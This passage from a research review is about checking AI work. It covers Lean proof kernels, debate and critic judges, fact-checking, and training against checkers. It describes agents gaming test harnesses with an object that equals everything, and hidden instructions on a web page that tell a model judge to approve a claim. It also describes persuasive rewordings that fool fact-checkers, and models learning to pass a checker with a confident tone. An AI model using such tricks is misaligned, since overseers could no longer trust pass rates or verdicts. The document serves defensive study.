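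Lean 4.35.0, released in October 2026, makes such comparisons easier. One command exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox with the official kernel. A stricter mode adds four other kernels and a version of the official one that stops when it detects memory corruption. De Moura warns in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that this approach does not yet scale to the largest projects. Some members of the community are proposing libraries of more than a billion lines.

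Two of the four additional kernels come with proofs about their own code. Claude wrote the first, con-leche, and proved it consistent under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight threads, and executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

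A judge might use con-leche to check proofs by Claude, so an AI system would have written both the proof and its checker. This would break the rule if the judge had to take con-leche on trust. The judge doesn't have to, because the official kernel has checked con-leche's consistency proof, and a person can read what that proof states. The judge still has to trust that the official kernel checked that one proof correctly.

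The remaining assumption about set theory is fairly mild. Lean's logic is known to be consistent exactly when standard set theory, plus the assumption that there are infinitely many *inaccessible cardinals* (very large infinite sizes), is consistent. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove the stronger result that the two systems have exactly the same theorems in second-order arithmetic, the language of whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. A mathematician who accepts this extended set theory therefore has no extra reason to distrust Lean's logic on such statements.

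The consistency proof doesn't cover the compiler and runtime that turn con-leche into a working program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking procedure. The result, con-ron, uses a different compiler and runtime, so a fault in Lean's compiler that could affect con-leche is unlikely to exist in Rust's.

### A verified library with bugs outside the proof

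A verified program has a trusted computing base too. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the zlib compression program, and proved theorems about it. One theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original. A program that never changed the data would also satisfy this theorem, so lean-zip also needs theorems about the compression format.

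In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Gopinathan describes an experiment in which Claude tried to break the library. Gopinathan first removed the proofs and documentation so that Claude would not give up on code it knew to be verified. Claude ran 16 fuzz testers for about 19 hours, for a total of 105.8 million runs. It found no memory errors in the code covered by the proofs, but found two bugs outside that code.

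One bug was in the code that reads ZIP archives. An archive records the size of its contents, and the program used that size without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program first compares the recorded size with the size of the file. The proofs were correct, but the specification left out this part of the library, and nobody had written any theorems about it.

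The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. When a program requested an enormous block of memory, the size calculation overflowed to a small number, so the runtime reserved only about 23 bytes and the program could write past the end of them. The bug affected every version of Lean at the time, and the library's theorems could not rule it out because they assume that the runtime works.

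The two bugs need different remedies. More theorems could cover the archive reader. Developers would then have to decide how it should handle a false size. The runtime needs ordinary testing or its own proof. De Moura lists verifying parts of Lean's compiler among the remaining work.

### Test harnesses, citation fetchers and other checks

The same rule applies to code tests, where many checkers are easier to tamper with than Lean's kernel. If an agent can edit the tests, it can choose which claim is checked. Zhong and colleagues reduced gaming by making tests read-only, but a program can still interfere with a test harness that runs in the same process. For example, a Python program can return an object that is defined to equal everything. If the harness compares that object directly with the expected answer, every test passes.

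The solution is similar to exporting a proof. The submitted program runs in a sandbox and returns its answer as plain text, and a separate process compares that text with the expected output. The expected output stays outside the sandbox, where the program can't read it.

Reservoir's *lean eval*, a test harness for AI provers, makes a similar division between files. The solver controls its submission and any helper files. It is not supposed to edit the trusted files, which are the statement, the settings and the file that connects the submission to Comparator. Labeling these files as trusted doesn't prevent the solver from editing them, so whoever runs the final check should use fresh copies.

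A citation fetcher needs the same separation:

- The prover may supply a link or identifier, but the judge's own software should retrieve the page. Text that the prover pasted into its answer is not evidence of what the page contains.
- The prover should not be able to edit the page. A link to a public wiki or to the prover's own site fails this condition.
- The judge should save a dated copy, so that later checks use the same text.
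- A model that reads the page must treat it as data. A page can contain hidden instructions to approve the claim, which would give its author some control over the checker.

Exact matching against the saved copy then shows that the words were on that page at that time, but deciding whether they support the claim still takes judgment.

In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) tries to extend formal checking to some of the steps around such judgments. A *proof-carrying certificate* is a result with a proof that it meets a stated condition. Lean's kernel checks the proof, and the certificate must list every assumption the proof uses beyond the standard axioms. One such assumption can be that a language model has correctly judged whether a passage supports a claim.

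In one illustration, a clinical tool splits its recommendation into separate claims and reports 95% support overall, even though a drug's label contradicts the claim that the patient's kidney function is within the safe range for that drug. Koomullil's certificate counts contradicting evidence separately, so the average can't hide it, and blocks the answer if there is too much. Lean can verify that the rule was applied correctly, but not that the model read the label correctly.

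Koomullil tested this on a public set of questions with added contradictions. The certificate caught all the contradictions and wrongly blocked 6.4% of answers. To catch them all, a simpler method based on text similarity had to wrongly block 26.6%. These results come from the fifth version of the test, after Koomullil had revised the hypotheses, so they need repeating on new data.

Another test covered an AI agent working with files. The agent could only propose actions, and a small program carried out those that met written conditions. The program blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil inserted, short of the 95% target, and blocked no harmless ones. A list of forbidden patterns blocked 28% of the unsafe actions. The records showed which conditions needed extending, so the main weakness, as in the archive reader, was an incomplete specification.

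## Deciding which claims to check and how to read the result

A judge rarely has time to check everything. Suppose a report makes 40 factual claims, two of them false, and the judge can check five. If the judge picks the five at random, the chance of missing both false claims is

(35 × 34) ÷ (40 × 39) ≈ 76%.

Five checks therefore find a false claim only about 24% of the time. It takes 12 checks to have an even chance of finding one, and 31 to have a 95% chance. A clean result is also weak evidence that the report has no false claims. If half of all such reports contain two false claims and the other half contain none, five passed checks lower the chance that this report is faulty from 50% to 43%.

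If an opponent knows which claims are false, it can name one, and the judge needs only one check to confirm the error. The judge doesn't have to trust the opponent, because the check will confirm the claim if it is true. The logarithmic query bounds that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved depend on an opponent that can find the error. Without one, a judge can still do better than choosing at random from all the claims by working out which ones matter to the conclusion. If the conclusion depends on eight of the 40 claims and both false ones are among those eight, five random checks within the eight will find at least one false claim 89% of the time.

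This arithmetic assumes that every check gives the right result and that the judge knows what to make of it.

### Queries that made a judge less accurate

The experiment with the "without dispute" penalty tested a judge that chose which claims to check. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-long descriptions of three invented worlds and 106 questions about them, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Each question required combining several facts from a description. For each question, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and argued for opposite answers in three separate debates.

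The judge was either a third copy of the 70B model or Llama 3 8B, and it had access only to the debate. It could then query an oracle about assertions made in the debate. The oracle was another copy of the 70B model, which had the description and could output "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Queries allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
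| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

Each figure for up to five queries comes from 318 debates. The 70B judge made 6 mistakes without queries and 28 with one query, an increase too large to be due to chance. The 8B judge's increase from 59 mistakes to 68 could be due to chance.

The experimenter read the debates that a judge got right without queries but wrong with them. In about 60% of the 70B judge's cases, the judge had asked the oracle about a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater, and the oracle had replied "no". In the penalty example, the "no" seemed to apply to the payment as well as to the absence of a dispute.

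In about 80% of its cases, the 8B judge had confirmed a true statement by the dishonest debater that had no bearing on the answer. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened the economy of a country called the Ossene Compact. The right answer is "strengthened", because the blockade forced the Compact to develop iron smelting. The dishonest debater stressed that the Compact had lost its supply of tin. A judge who checked this with the oracle and got a "yes" would have learned nothing useful, because the loss fits both answers.

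The study tested only one oracle design, and the experimenter thinks the misleading "no" replies may reflect that design more than a weakness of debate. The models are also small by current standards. The perfect score with 20 queries comes from only 39 debates, and a judge with a true error rate of 7% would judge that many without a mistake about 6% of the time. Still, the results show that a few badly chosen queries can be worse than none.

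### When a critic helps the judge

The debaters in that experiment had no say in what the judge asked. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied a setup where a second model can point out faults to the judge. A strong model, the proposer, answers a question and defends its answer. Another copy of the same model, the critic, agrees or disagrees and gives reasons. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is right.

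The judge sees the full problem and the full answer, so the critic can't help by revealing hidden text. The baseline is consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own answer without a critic. The programming questions were 976 problems from the collection Wang and colleagues built. The logic questions were 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, each answered with a grid that must match the correct one exactly.

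Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. Each kind of answer has its own F1 score:

F1 for right answers = 2 × right answers accepted ÷ (2 × right answers accepted + all mistaken verdicts)

F1 for wrong answers = 2 × wrong answers rejected ÷ (2 × wrong answers rejected + all mistaken verdicts)

Macro-F1 is the average of a judge's F1 score for right answers and its F1 score for wrong ones. If 75 of 100 answers are right and the judge accepts all 100, the judge is 75% accurate. Its F1 is 0.86 for right answers but 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.43.

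| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic | Judge did its own checking, no critic | Judge did its own checking, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
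| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The last two columns cover only correct verdicts and show how often the judge did its own work, such as tracing the code, instead of repeating what a debater had said. Claude Opus classified the transcripts and no person rechecked its labels, so small differences between these figures mean little.

The critic helped in three of the five pairings, and the changes in the other two were not statistically significant. Elasky and colleagues conclude that for debate to help, the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims rather than accept them as testimony. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge scored 0.66 from the answer alone and the critic scored about 0.86. With the critic's first message, the judge reached 0.85.

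In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once it had a critic. These two problems occurred together, so the experiment can't show how much each one matters. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule.

Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, wrongly accepted answers fell from 18.3% of all verdicts to 8.3%, while wrongly rejected ones stayed below 1%. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic made no significant difference in the larger Qwen pairing and lowered the score by 5.6 points in the smaller one.

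The critic adds less when the judge does better alone. Replacing Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3.5-122B as the judge raised the score in consultancies from 0.69 to 0.81 but hardly changed the score in debates, so the gain from the critic fell from 14.0 points to 3.3.

The judge's instructions also affected the results. The original ones told it to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example of its own. In response, Qwen3.5-35B sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. In one case it overruled a proposer and a critic who were both right, citing an error that the preceding line of code prevents. Simpler instructions raised its consultancy score to 0.77, which reduced the gain from the critic to 7.3 points. The same change made gpt-oss-20B less accurate, partly because it began to format its verdicts incorrectly.

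In the three pairings where debate helped, rebuttals added no measurable benefit. The judge did as well with only the answer and the critic's first message, and its verdicts matched those from full debates 94–99% of the time. Leaving out the rest of the debate cut the cost per question by half to three quarters, not counting the cost of producing the answer. Michael and colleagues had recommended at least one round of replies, but their judges couldn't see the story, so a reply could bring new evidence. Rebuttals might also help train debaters, which Elasky and colleagues did not test.

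### Two objections to a program

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal compare a programming case in which the critic's objection worked with one in which it didn't. In the first, a program had to build a tree with *n* points whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. (A point's subtree is that point and everything below it.) The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the program rejected only totals below *n*.

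Without the critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked it out for itself. It tried three points with a total of 3, found that the total must be at least 5, and rejected the program.

In the second case, a program printed 4 for the input 0, when the correct output was 1. The critic named that input. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, incorrectly wrote in a table that the program had a special rule for 0, and it accepted the program with 99% confidence.

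The judges in this study read the code but did not run it. If they had run the second program on the input 0, they would have seen it give the wrong output. The obvious improvement is to have the critic name an input and let software run the program on it, much as Deng and colleagues replay the failing inputs that Arbiter proposes.

Running the code would also expose false objections. Critics objected to a right answer in 3–11% of programming cases but in less than 2% of logic puzzles, where a false objection is harder to make plausible. One critic skipped a line that updates a counter when tracing a correct program, then repeated the same faulty trace after the proposer pointed out the omission. Critics missed faults more often than they raised false objections, endorsing a wrong answer in 7–20% of all cases.

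### Mistakes by the person or model doing the checking

People also make mistakes when they check. Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, each with two possible answers and a long response from GPT-4. The participants could research the questions online, and half of them also received questions from GPT-4 meant to guide their research.

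After doing the research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. The guidance gave no overall advantage. In a preliminary experiment with 192 other people, GPT-3.5 alone answered 75% of the questions correctly, but people who could question it answered 69%. Access to sources or to the model therefore doesn't guarantee a useful check, especially if the person already expects the answer to be right.

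Zhang and colleagues work out how such mistakes affect a series of checks. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let *c* be the lowest chance that the person does so. In the worst case, every check that the person gets wrong passes the claim. A false claim then passes one check with probability at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

Suppose the conference organiser's schedule has 100 requirements, and the organiser carries out 90% of checks correctly. If the schedule is faulty, a random check is guaranteed only a 0.9% chance of exposing a conflict, instead of 1%. The organiser needs 332 passed checks to keep the chance of accepting a faulty schedule below 5%, which is more work than checking all 100 requirements once. A faultless schedule must also pass all 332 checks, and it would almost never be accepted if every mistake by the organiser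 counted as a failure.

Splitting a large check into smaller ones can help when the large one is hard to do. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, a person must check the product of two 20 × 20 matrices, accepting a wrong product at most 5% of the time and a right one at least 90% of the time.

| Method | Wrong product accepted, at most | Right product accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices once | 6.2% | 93.8% |
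| Run Freivalds' check five times | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the second method meets both targets. Using four runs would mean accepting too many wrong products, and using six would mean rejecting too many right ones. These figures are based on assumed error rates because no people took part. If direct multiplication were somewhat easier than assumed, it would meet both targets too.

A model's reliability as a checker can change with the subject. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of right first answers unchanged and 15% of wrong ones. On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of right ones and 32% of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, Haiku's acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 4.5 on GPQA Diamond and by about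 0.8 on the harder questions, where acceptance was therefore no evidence that an answer was right.

### Choosing and wording a check

The following procedure combines these results. No experiment has tested it as a whole.

1. Try the arrangement on questions with known answers. Elasky and colleagues advise measuring whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge does alone, and reading transcripts to see whether the judge checks what the critic asserts. If either condition fails, a stronger judge is probably a better use of resources than a longer debate.
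2. Ask the critic for an objection that a trusted check can settle, such as an input on which the program fails or a line in the source that contradicts the claim. Let the critic agree with the answer, because a critic that must always object will have to invent faults in correct answers.
3. Before running the check, write down what each possible result would mean. If the verdict would be the same either way, check something else. The question about the Compact's tin would fail this test.
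4. Ask about one fact at a time. Whether the Directorate paid the penalty and whether anyone disputed it are separate questions. The checker should be able to reply that the source doesn't address the point, and should quote the passage it relied on so that software can match the quotation.
5. Keep a few checks for claims chosen at random, in case the critic misses a fault or hides one. In the report with 40 claims, two random checks find one of two false claims only 10% of the time. If ten claims are false, they find one 44% of the time.

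The random checks in the last step protect mainly against widespread errors. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if the organiser uses a random check only a fifth of the time and otherwise follows up on the conversation, the number of passed checks needed for the same guarantee rises from 332 to 1,663. This is because the chance that a follow-up question will expose a conflict is unknown.

### Weighing the result

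A judge should usually repeat a failed check before rejecting an answer. Suppose a person checking claims wrongly fails 10% of true claims and wrongly passes 10% of false ones. A report with no false claims then passes five checks only 59% of the time. If the judge rejects the report only when a failed check fails again, it passes 95% of the time. But repeating failed checks also lowers the chance that checking a false claim leads to rejection, from 90% to 81%.

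These figures assume that the second check is independent of the first. The critic that repeated its faulty trace shows why a different person or method should do the second check.

The check itself may also be wrong. Elasky and colleagues used language models to audit the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and flagged problems in 57% of them. One task asked for a series of dates with both endpoints included. For January 1 to January 10 that means ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten. The judge accepted them, but both programs failed the test. A judge who relied on the test alone would have rejected two reasonable answers.

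How far a result should move the judge also depends on how confident the judge was beforehand. Suppose a judge is 98% sure that the honest debater is right, which is about how often the 70B judge was right without queries. The judge asks about a statement that is true if that debater is right and false otherwise. The oracle replies "no" to 95% of false statements but also to 5% of true ones. After a "no", the odds in favour of the honest debater are

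49 × (0.05 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 2.6 to 1.

The judge should now be 72% sure, but should not change sides. A second "no" from an independent source would lower the figure to 12% and justify a change. Asking the same oracle again would add little.

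## True evidence that misleads the judge

Choosing checks carefully helps only if at least one of them would fail, and every statement in a misleading answer can pass. Suppose a doctor asks whether a drug is safe for people with kidney disease, and every quotation in the answer is genuine. The table shows four ways the answer could still mislead.

| How the answer misleads | Example | Sign to look for | Remedy |
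|---|---|---|---|
| It omits contrary evidence | It quotes a trial that found no harm but not a larger one that did | All the evidence points one way on a question where studies usually differ | Have someone other than the prover search for contrary evidence |
| Its evidence is true but irrelevant | It quotes the date when a regulator approved the drug | The evidence would be just as likely if the answer were wrong | Decide what a result would mean before running the check |
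| It supports an easier claim | It shows that the drug is safe for healthy adults | The people, period, amount or certainty differ from those in the question | Write down the exact claim before reading the answer, then compare the two |
| It surrounds the evidence with persuasive prose | It adds that any careful doctor would agree | Some sentences are about the judge, the author or other people's opinions | Judge the claim and the checked evidence without the prose |

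Omission is the hardest of these to notice. One-sided evidence is only a weak sign of omission, because studies of a drug that really is harmless also agree with each other. Signs of the other three can be seen in the answer itself. For example, a judge can find that an answer has substituted an easier claim by comparing it with the original, just as one can compare a Lean theorem with the problem it is meant to state and find that the theorem is weaker.

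### Judges that see both sides and choose one

Even if a search finds the contrary evidence, the judge still has to take it into account. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested whether model judges do this. The judges could answer that the evidence supports a claim, refutes it, is insufficient, or is conflicting. Their instructions also reserved "conflicting" for claims that are literally true but leave out context that would change the impression they give.

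The 285 claims came from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims that people had matched with evidence and a verdict. For 150 of them, the verdict was "conflicting". One was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models had both pieces of evidence and answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 96%. That verdict would be fine for most people, but it leaves out the exception that patients with lung disease need to know about.

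The table shows how often four newer models answered "supports" or "refutes" when the correct verdict was "conflicting".

| Judge | Standard instructions | Brief, neutral instructions | After listing the evidence for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 63% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 64% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 59% | 25% |

The standard instructions strongly favoured "conflicting". They listed four situations in which to use it, included a rule against reducing such cases to "refutes", and gave three worked examples. The neutral instructions only defined the four verdicts. Explaining when to use the right verdict therefore makes a large difference, and offering it to a judge is not enough on its own.

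Making the judges list the evidence for each side before answering helped three of the four. One of the three, GPT-5.6 Terra, made 17 fewer errors on the conflicting claims but wrongly answered "conflicting" on 11 more of the 100 claims with one-sided evidence.

The models had often noticed the conflict. In a fresh conversation, Xu gave each model the same evidence and asked only whether it contained both important support and important refutation, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both in 29 of the 44 cases where it had chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. Both models rarely reported a conflict where they had correctly chosen a side, so they were not just agreeing with the question. The test was unreliable for the other two models, which often missed conflicts they had reported earlier.

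Neither confidence nor voting solved the problem. The panel's average confidence was 90% when it wrongly chose a side and 93% when it was right to choose one. In 13 of the 27 wrong panel verdicts, one of the three judges declined to choose a side and the other two outvoted it, a warning that is lost if a system reports only the majority verdict.

The exact error rates depend on labels that may not be reliable. When two people reviewed 20 of the claims, one marked three as conflicting and the other marked two, and no claim was marked by both. Xu therefore treats the rates as disagreement with the benchmark rather than confirmed mistakes. The results from the fresh conversations are more convincing because they come from comparing a model's verdict with its own reading of the evidence.

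### Persuasive wording

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether persuasive language affects how model judges grade mathematics, where it should have no effect. They had GPT-4o write solutions containing deliberate errors, and people checked that a grader could still follow the reasoning in each one. Fourteen model judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without added remarks that left the mathematics unchanged. The remarks were of seven kinds, such as flattery or an expert's supposed approval.

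The effect varied widely in the detailed results for four of the judges. Claims that a solution matched the judge's past assessments raised the average score in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and problem set, by about 3.6% on average in those 22. Appeals to pity raised it in only seven of the 24. The largest increase from a single kind of remark was 8%, when GPT-3.5-turbo's average on one set rose from 3.88 to 4.19.

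Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge was vulnerable, but the remarks often backfired with GPT-4o, lowering its average score in 28 of 42 combinations. Even without any remarks, GPT-3.5-turbo gave faulty solutions an average of about 4 out of 5, so its failure to find the errors mattered far more than the remarks did.

Showing the judge a rival solution did not remove the effect. When Qwen 2.5 14B compared two solutions to each of 100 problems, adding persuasive remarks to one raised its share of wins from 36% to as much as 42%. Most of the extra wins came from former ties, and a change of six points on 100 problems could partly be chance. Telling the judge to ignore persuasion helped against some kinds of remarks but not others, and asking it to reason step by step tended to increase the effect. Removing the remarks before judging is more dependable, and it fits Khan and colleagues'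 finding that their model judge did best with quotations alone.

Removing the prose does not help when the claim itself is worded persuasively. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to reword true and false claims from two fact-checking benchmarks, FEVER and FEVEROUS, in 15 persuasive styles. A fact-checking model then received each reworded claim with the correct evidence from Wikipedia. On FEVER, its accuracy fell from 94% to 76%.

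The next table shows how often rewording reversed a correct verdict. "Worst rewording" means an attacker could see the model's scores and pick the most damaging version of each claim.

| Error | FEVER, average rewording | FEVER, worst rewording | FEVEROUS, average rewording | FEVEROUS, worst rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a false claim | 7% | 76% | 4% | 43% |
| Rejected a true claim | 39% | 100% | 45% | 99.9% |

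Most of the lost accuracy came from rejecting true claims. When the model had the evidence, an average rewording seldom got a false claim accepted, but an attacker with many attempts often succeeded. These worst-case figures may be somewhat too high, because Leite and colleagues kept a style if more than 80% of a checked sample still had the original verdict. Some rewordings may therefore have made a claim's truth unclear, and an attacker searching for the most confusing version would tend to pick those. The fact-checking models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to stronger ones.

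The most damaging style made claims vaguer, for example by turning "50 days" into "approximately one and a half months". This substitutes an easier claim, because more facts fit a vague statement than an exact one. Vague rewording got false claims accepted 38% of the time on FEVER but 15% on FEVEROUS, which supplies more than twice as much evidence per claim. If a claim is missing names, dates or amounts, a judge can ask for the exact claim before looking at the evidence.

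### How labels and citations affect readers

People can also misread the results of checks, especially when only some items have been checked. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 people 12 true and 12 false news headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines had a warning that fact-checkers disputed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warnings lowered the average accuracy rating of those headlines from 0.220 to 0.187, but the average rating of false headlines without a warning rose slightly, to 0.229. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing warning meant, 21.5% answered that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

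A second experiment asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. When no headlines were stamped, people would consider sharing 29.8% of the false ones. When three quarters of the false headlines had a large "FALSE" stamp, this fell to 16.1% for the stamped headlines but rose to 36.2% for the unstamped false ones. Across all the false headlines, sharing still fell from 29.8% to about 21%.

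Participants were partly reasonable to trust the unstamped headlines more, because they knew that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. Of the unstamped headlines, 80% were true, compared with 50% of all headlines. But the same inference also makes the 20% that were false more believable.

Stamping verified headlines "TRUE" slightly reversed the effect, because a missing stamp now clearly meant that nobody had checked the headline. The same remedy would suit a report in which a judge has checked five of 40 claims. If the judge marks only the failures, readers may assume that the other claims passed. Marking every claim "passed", "failed" or "not checked" avoids this.

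Later studies mostly concern labels for AI-generated content, and their results are mixed:

- *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people in total. Labelling some AI-generated images made unlabelled content seem more authentic. The labels also lowered belief in the posts that carried them, even when the posts were true.
- Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, found a similar effect with Instagram-style posts in Germany. It was about a fifth as large as the effect of a label on the image that carried it.
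- Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That’s another doom I haven’t thought about*, found that false claims with human-made images became more credible when other images had AI labels.
- *It Works When It Works* reports only limited evidence of the effect.
- *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports no significant effect on unlabelled headlines, whether the labels marked AI-generated or false ones.

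The effect on unlabelled items is therefore small and does not always appear, but the direct effect of a warning is better established. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) bases the conclusion in its title on combined data from 21 experiments with 14,133 participants.

A citation can also work as a label, because readers may take its presence as a sign that someone has checked the claim. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. The citations were either relevant web pages or random ones taken from earlier participants' questions.

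Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for differences between participants, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Random citations raised it by only about 0.13, about a third as much, which could be chance given the margins of error. Ding and colleagues nonetheless describe the increase as holding even for random citations.

Their finding that people rarely checked citations is stronger. Participants moved the mouse over a citation, which revealed its web address, for only 193 of 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%. Those in the random group who did so did not trust later answers any less. Few readers can notice irrelevant evidence if they check this rarely, so a citation should display the passage it relies on without the reader having to open anything.

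### When an opponent supplies the missing evidence

The main reply is that debate already deals with selective evidence, because if one side leaves something out, the other gains by showing it to the judge. This worked fairly well in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, where both debaters could read the full story. The reply holds only if the opponent knows about the missing evidence, can show it and gains from doing so, and if the judge then gives it proper weight.

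An opponent can't supply evidence it has never seen. If both debaters work from the same old medical guideline, neither will mention a trial published since. Letting the opponent search helps, but it may miss evidence if it uses the prover's wording in its queries. When Leite and colleagues used vaguely reworded claims as search queries, the share of necessary Wikipedia pages that appeared in the top five results fell by 54 percentage points with a keyword search and 44 with a search based on meaning. The opponent should therefore search using the original question.

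Debaters may also withhold evidence that would hurt both sides. Suppose two models argue over which of two commercial programs a hospital should buy, and both have evidence that a free program would do the job better. Each model can win by criticising the other's choice, but gains nothing by mentioning the free program. The same problem arises if two copies of a model share a goal that the evidence would frustrate, because both may stay silent even if revealing it would win the debate. Using models from different developers could reduce this risk, but it doesn't help when the rules of the debate reward both sides for silence. The judge could let a debater win by showing that both answers are wrong, or ask a third party to look for evidence against both.

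The judge may misuse the evidence even when the opponent supplies everything it should. The judges in Xu's experiment had the evidence an ideal opponent would supply, although nobody argued for either side. A debate between two fixed answers can make the problem worse because the judge can't say that each is partly right. When Xu removed the "conflicting" verdict, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose a side on 84% of the conflicting claims, even though it could still answer that there was not enough evidence. Judges in a debate need a verdict for mixed evidence and clear instructions about when to use it.

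An opponent's silence can also mislead the judge. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the prover has left out something important. If the opponent would reveal such an omission 80% of the time, its silence lowers that chance to 17%. If it would do so only 20% of the time, the chance is still 44%, and a judge who treats this silence like the first will trust the prover's answer far too much. Developers can estimate how often the opponent reveals omissions by removing important evidence from answers to questions they have already settled, then counting how often the opponent points out what is missing.

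## Training a model against a checker

Developers can also use a check during training by rewarding a model each time one of its answers passes. The model then gets better at passing. It may do so by giving more correct answers or by exploiting the check's mistakes, and the reward is the same either way.

Suppose a model answers 60% of problems correctly, and a checker passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. Of 100 answers, 62 pass and 60 of those are right, so a passed answer is right 97% of the time. Now suppose the checker passes a wrong answer exactly when its tone is confident. If the model learns during training to write every wrong answer in that tone, all 100 answers pass, and a passed answer is right only 60% of the time. A developer who watched only the pass rate would see it rise from 62% to 100%.

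According to Gupta and Joshi, the outcome depends on the checker's mistakes, the length of training, and the model. A model too weak to produce an answer that exploits a mistake can't learn to repeat that answer. In one study they review, Llama-3.1-8B resisted exploiting its checker even after priming, unlike Qwen models of similar size. A checker that worked well in training one model may therefore fail with a stronger one.

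Rising test scores don't prove that the checker works either. When researchers rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, its score on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on a newer competition, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. One suspected cause is that the Qwen model had memorised the problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Test problems therefore need to be newer than the model.

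### The prover-verifier game

A possible remedy is to train the checker too, so that it learns to resist the prover. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies this idea with small neural networks and calls the checker a *verifier*.

In one task, the verifier has to decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover sends it a message about the image, and the verifier answers yes or no. The two networks try to minimise different losses:

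verifier's loss = −log(probability that the verifier gives to the right answer)

prover's loss = −log(probability that the verifier gives to "yes")

The prover is therefore trained to get a "yes" whether or not there is a plus. The two networks' objectives agree when there is a plus and conflict when there isn't. After training, the prover sent the coordinates of the plus and the verifier accepted them. When there was no plus, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected them.

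Whether the game leads to such a result depends on which player chooses a strategy first. An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that neither player has a reason to change. A player that chooses first takes the other's best reply into account. Anil and colleagues compared eight orders of play, which differ in who chooses first and when the players learn which problem they face.

| Order of play | Does every equilibrium give a complete and sound check? | What can go wrong |
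|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, problem | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, problem, prover | Yes | Nothing |
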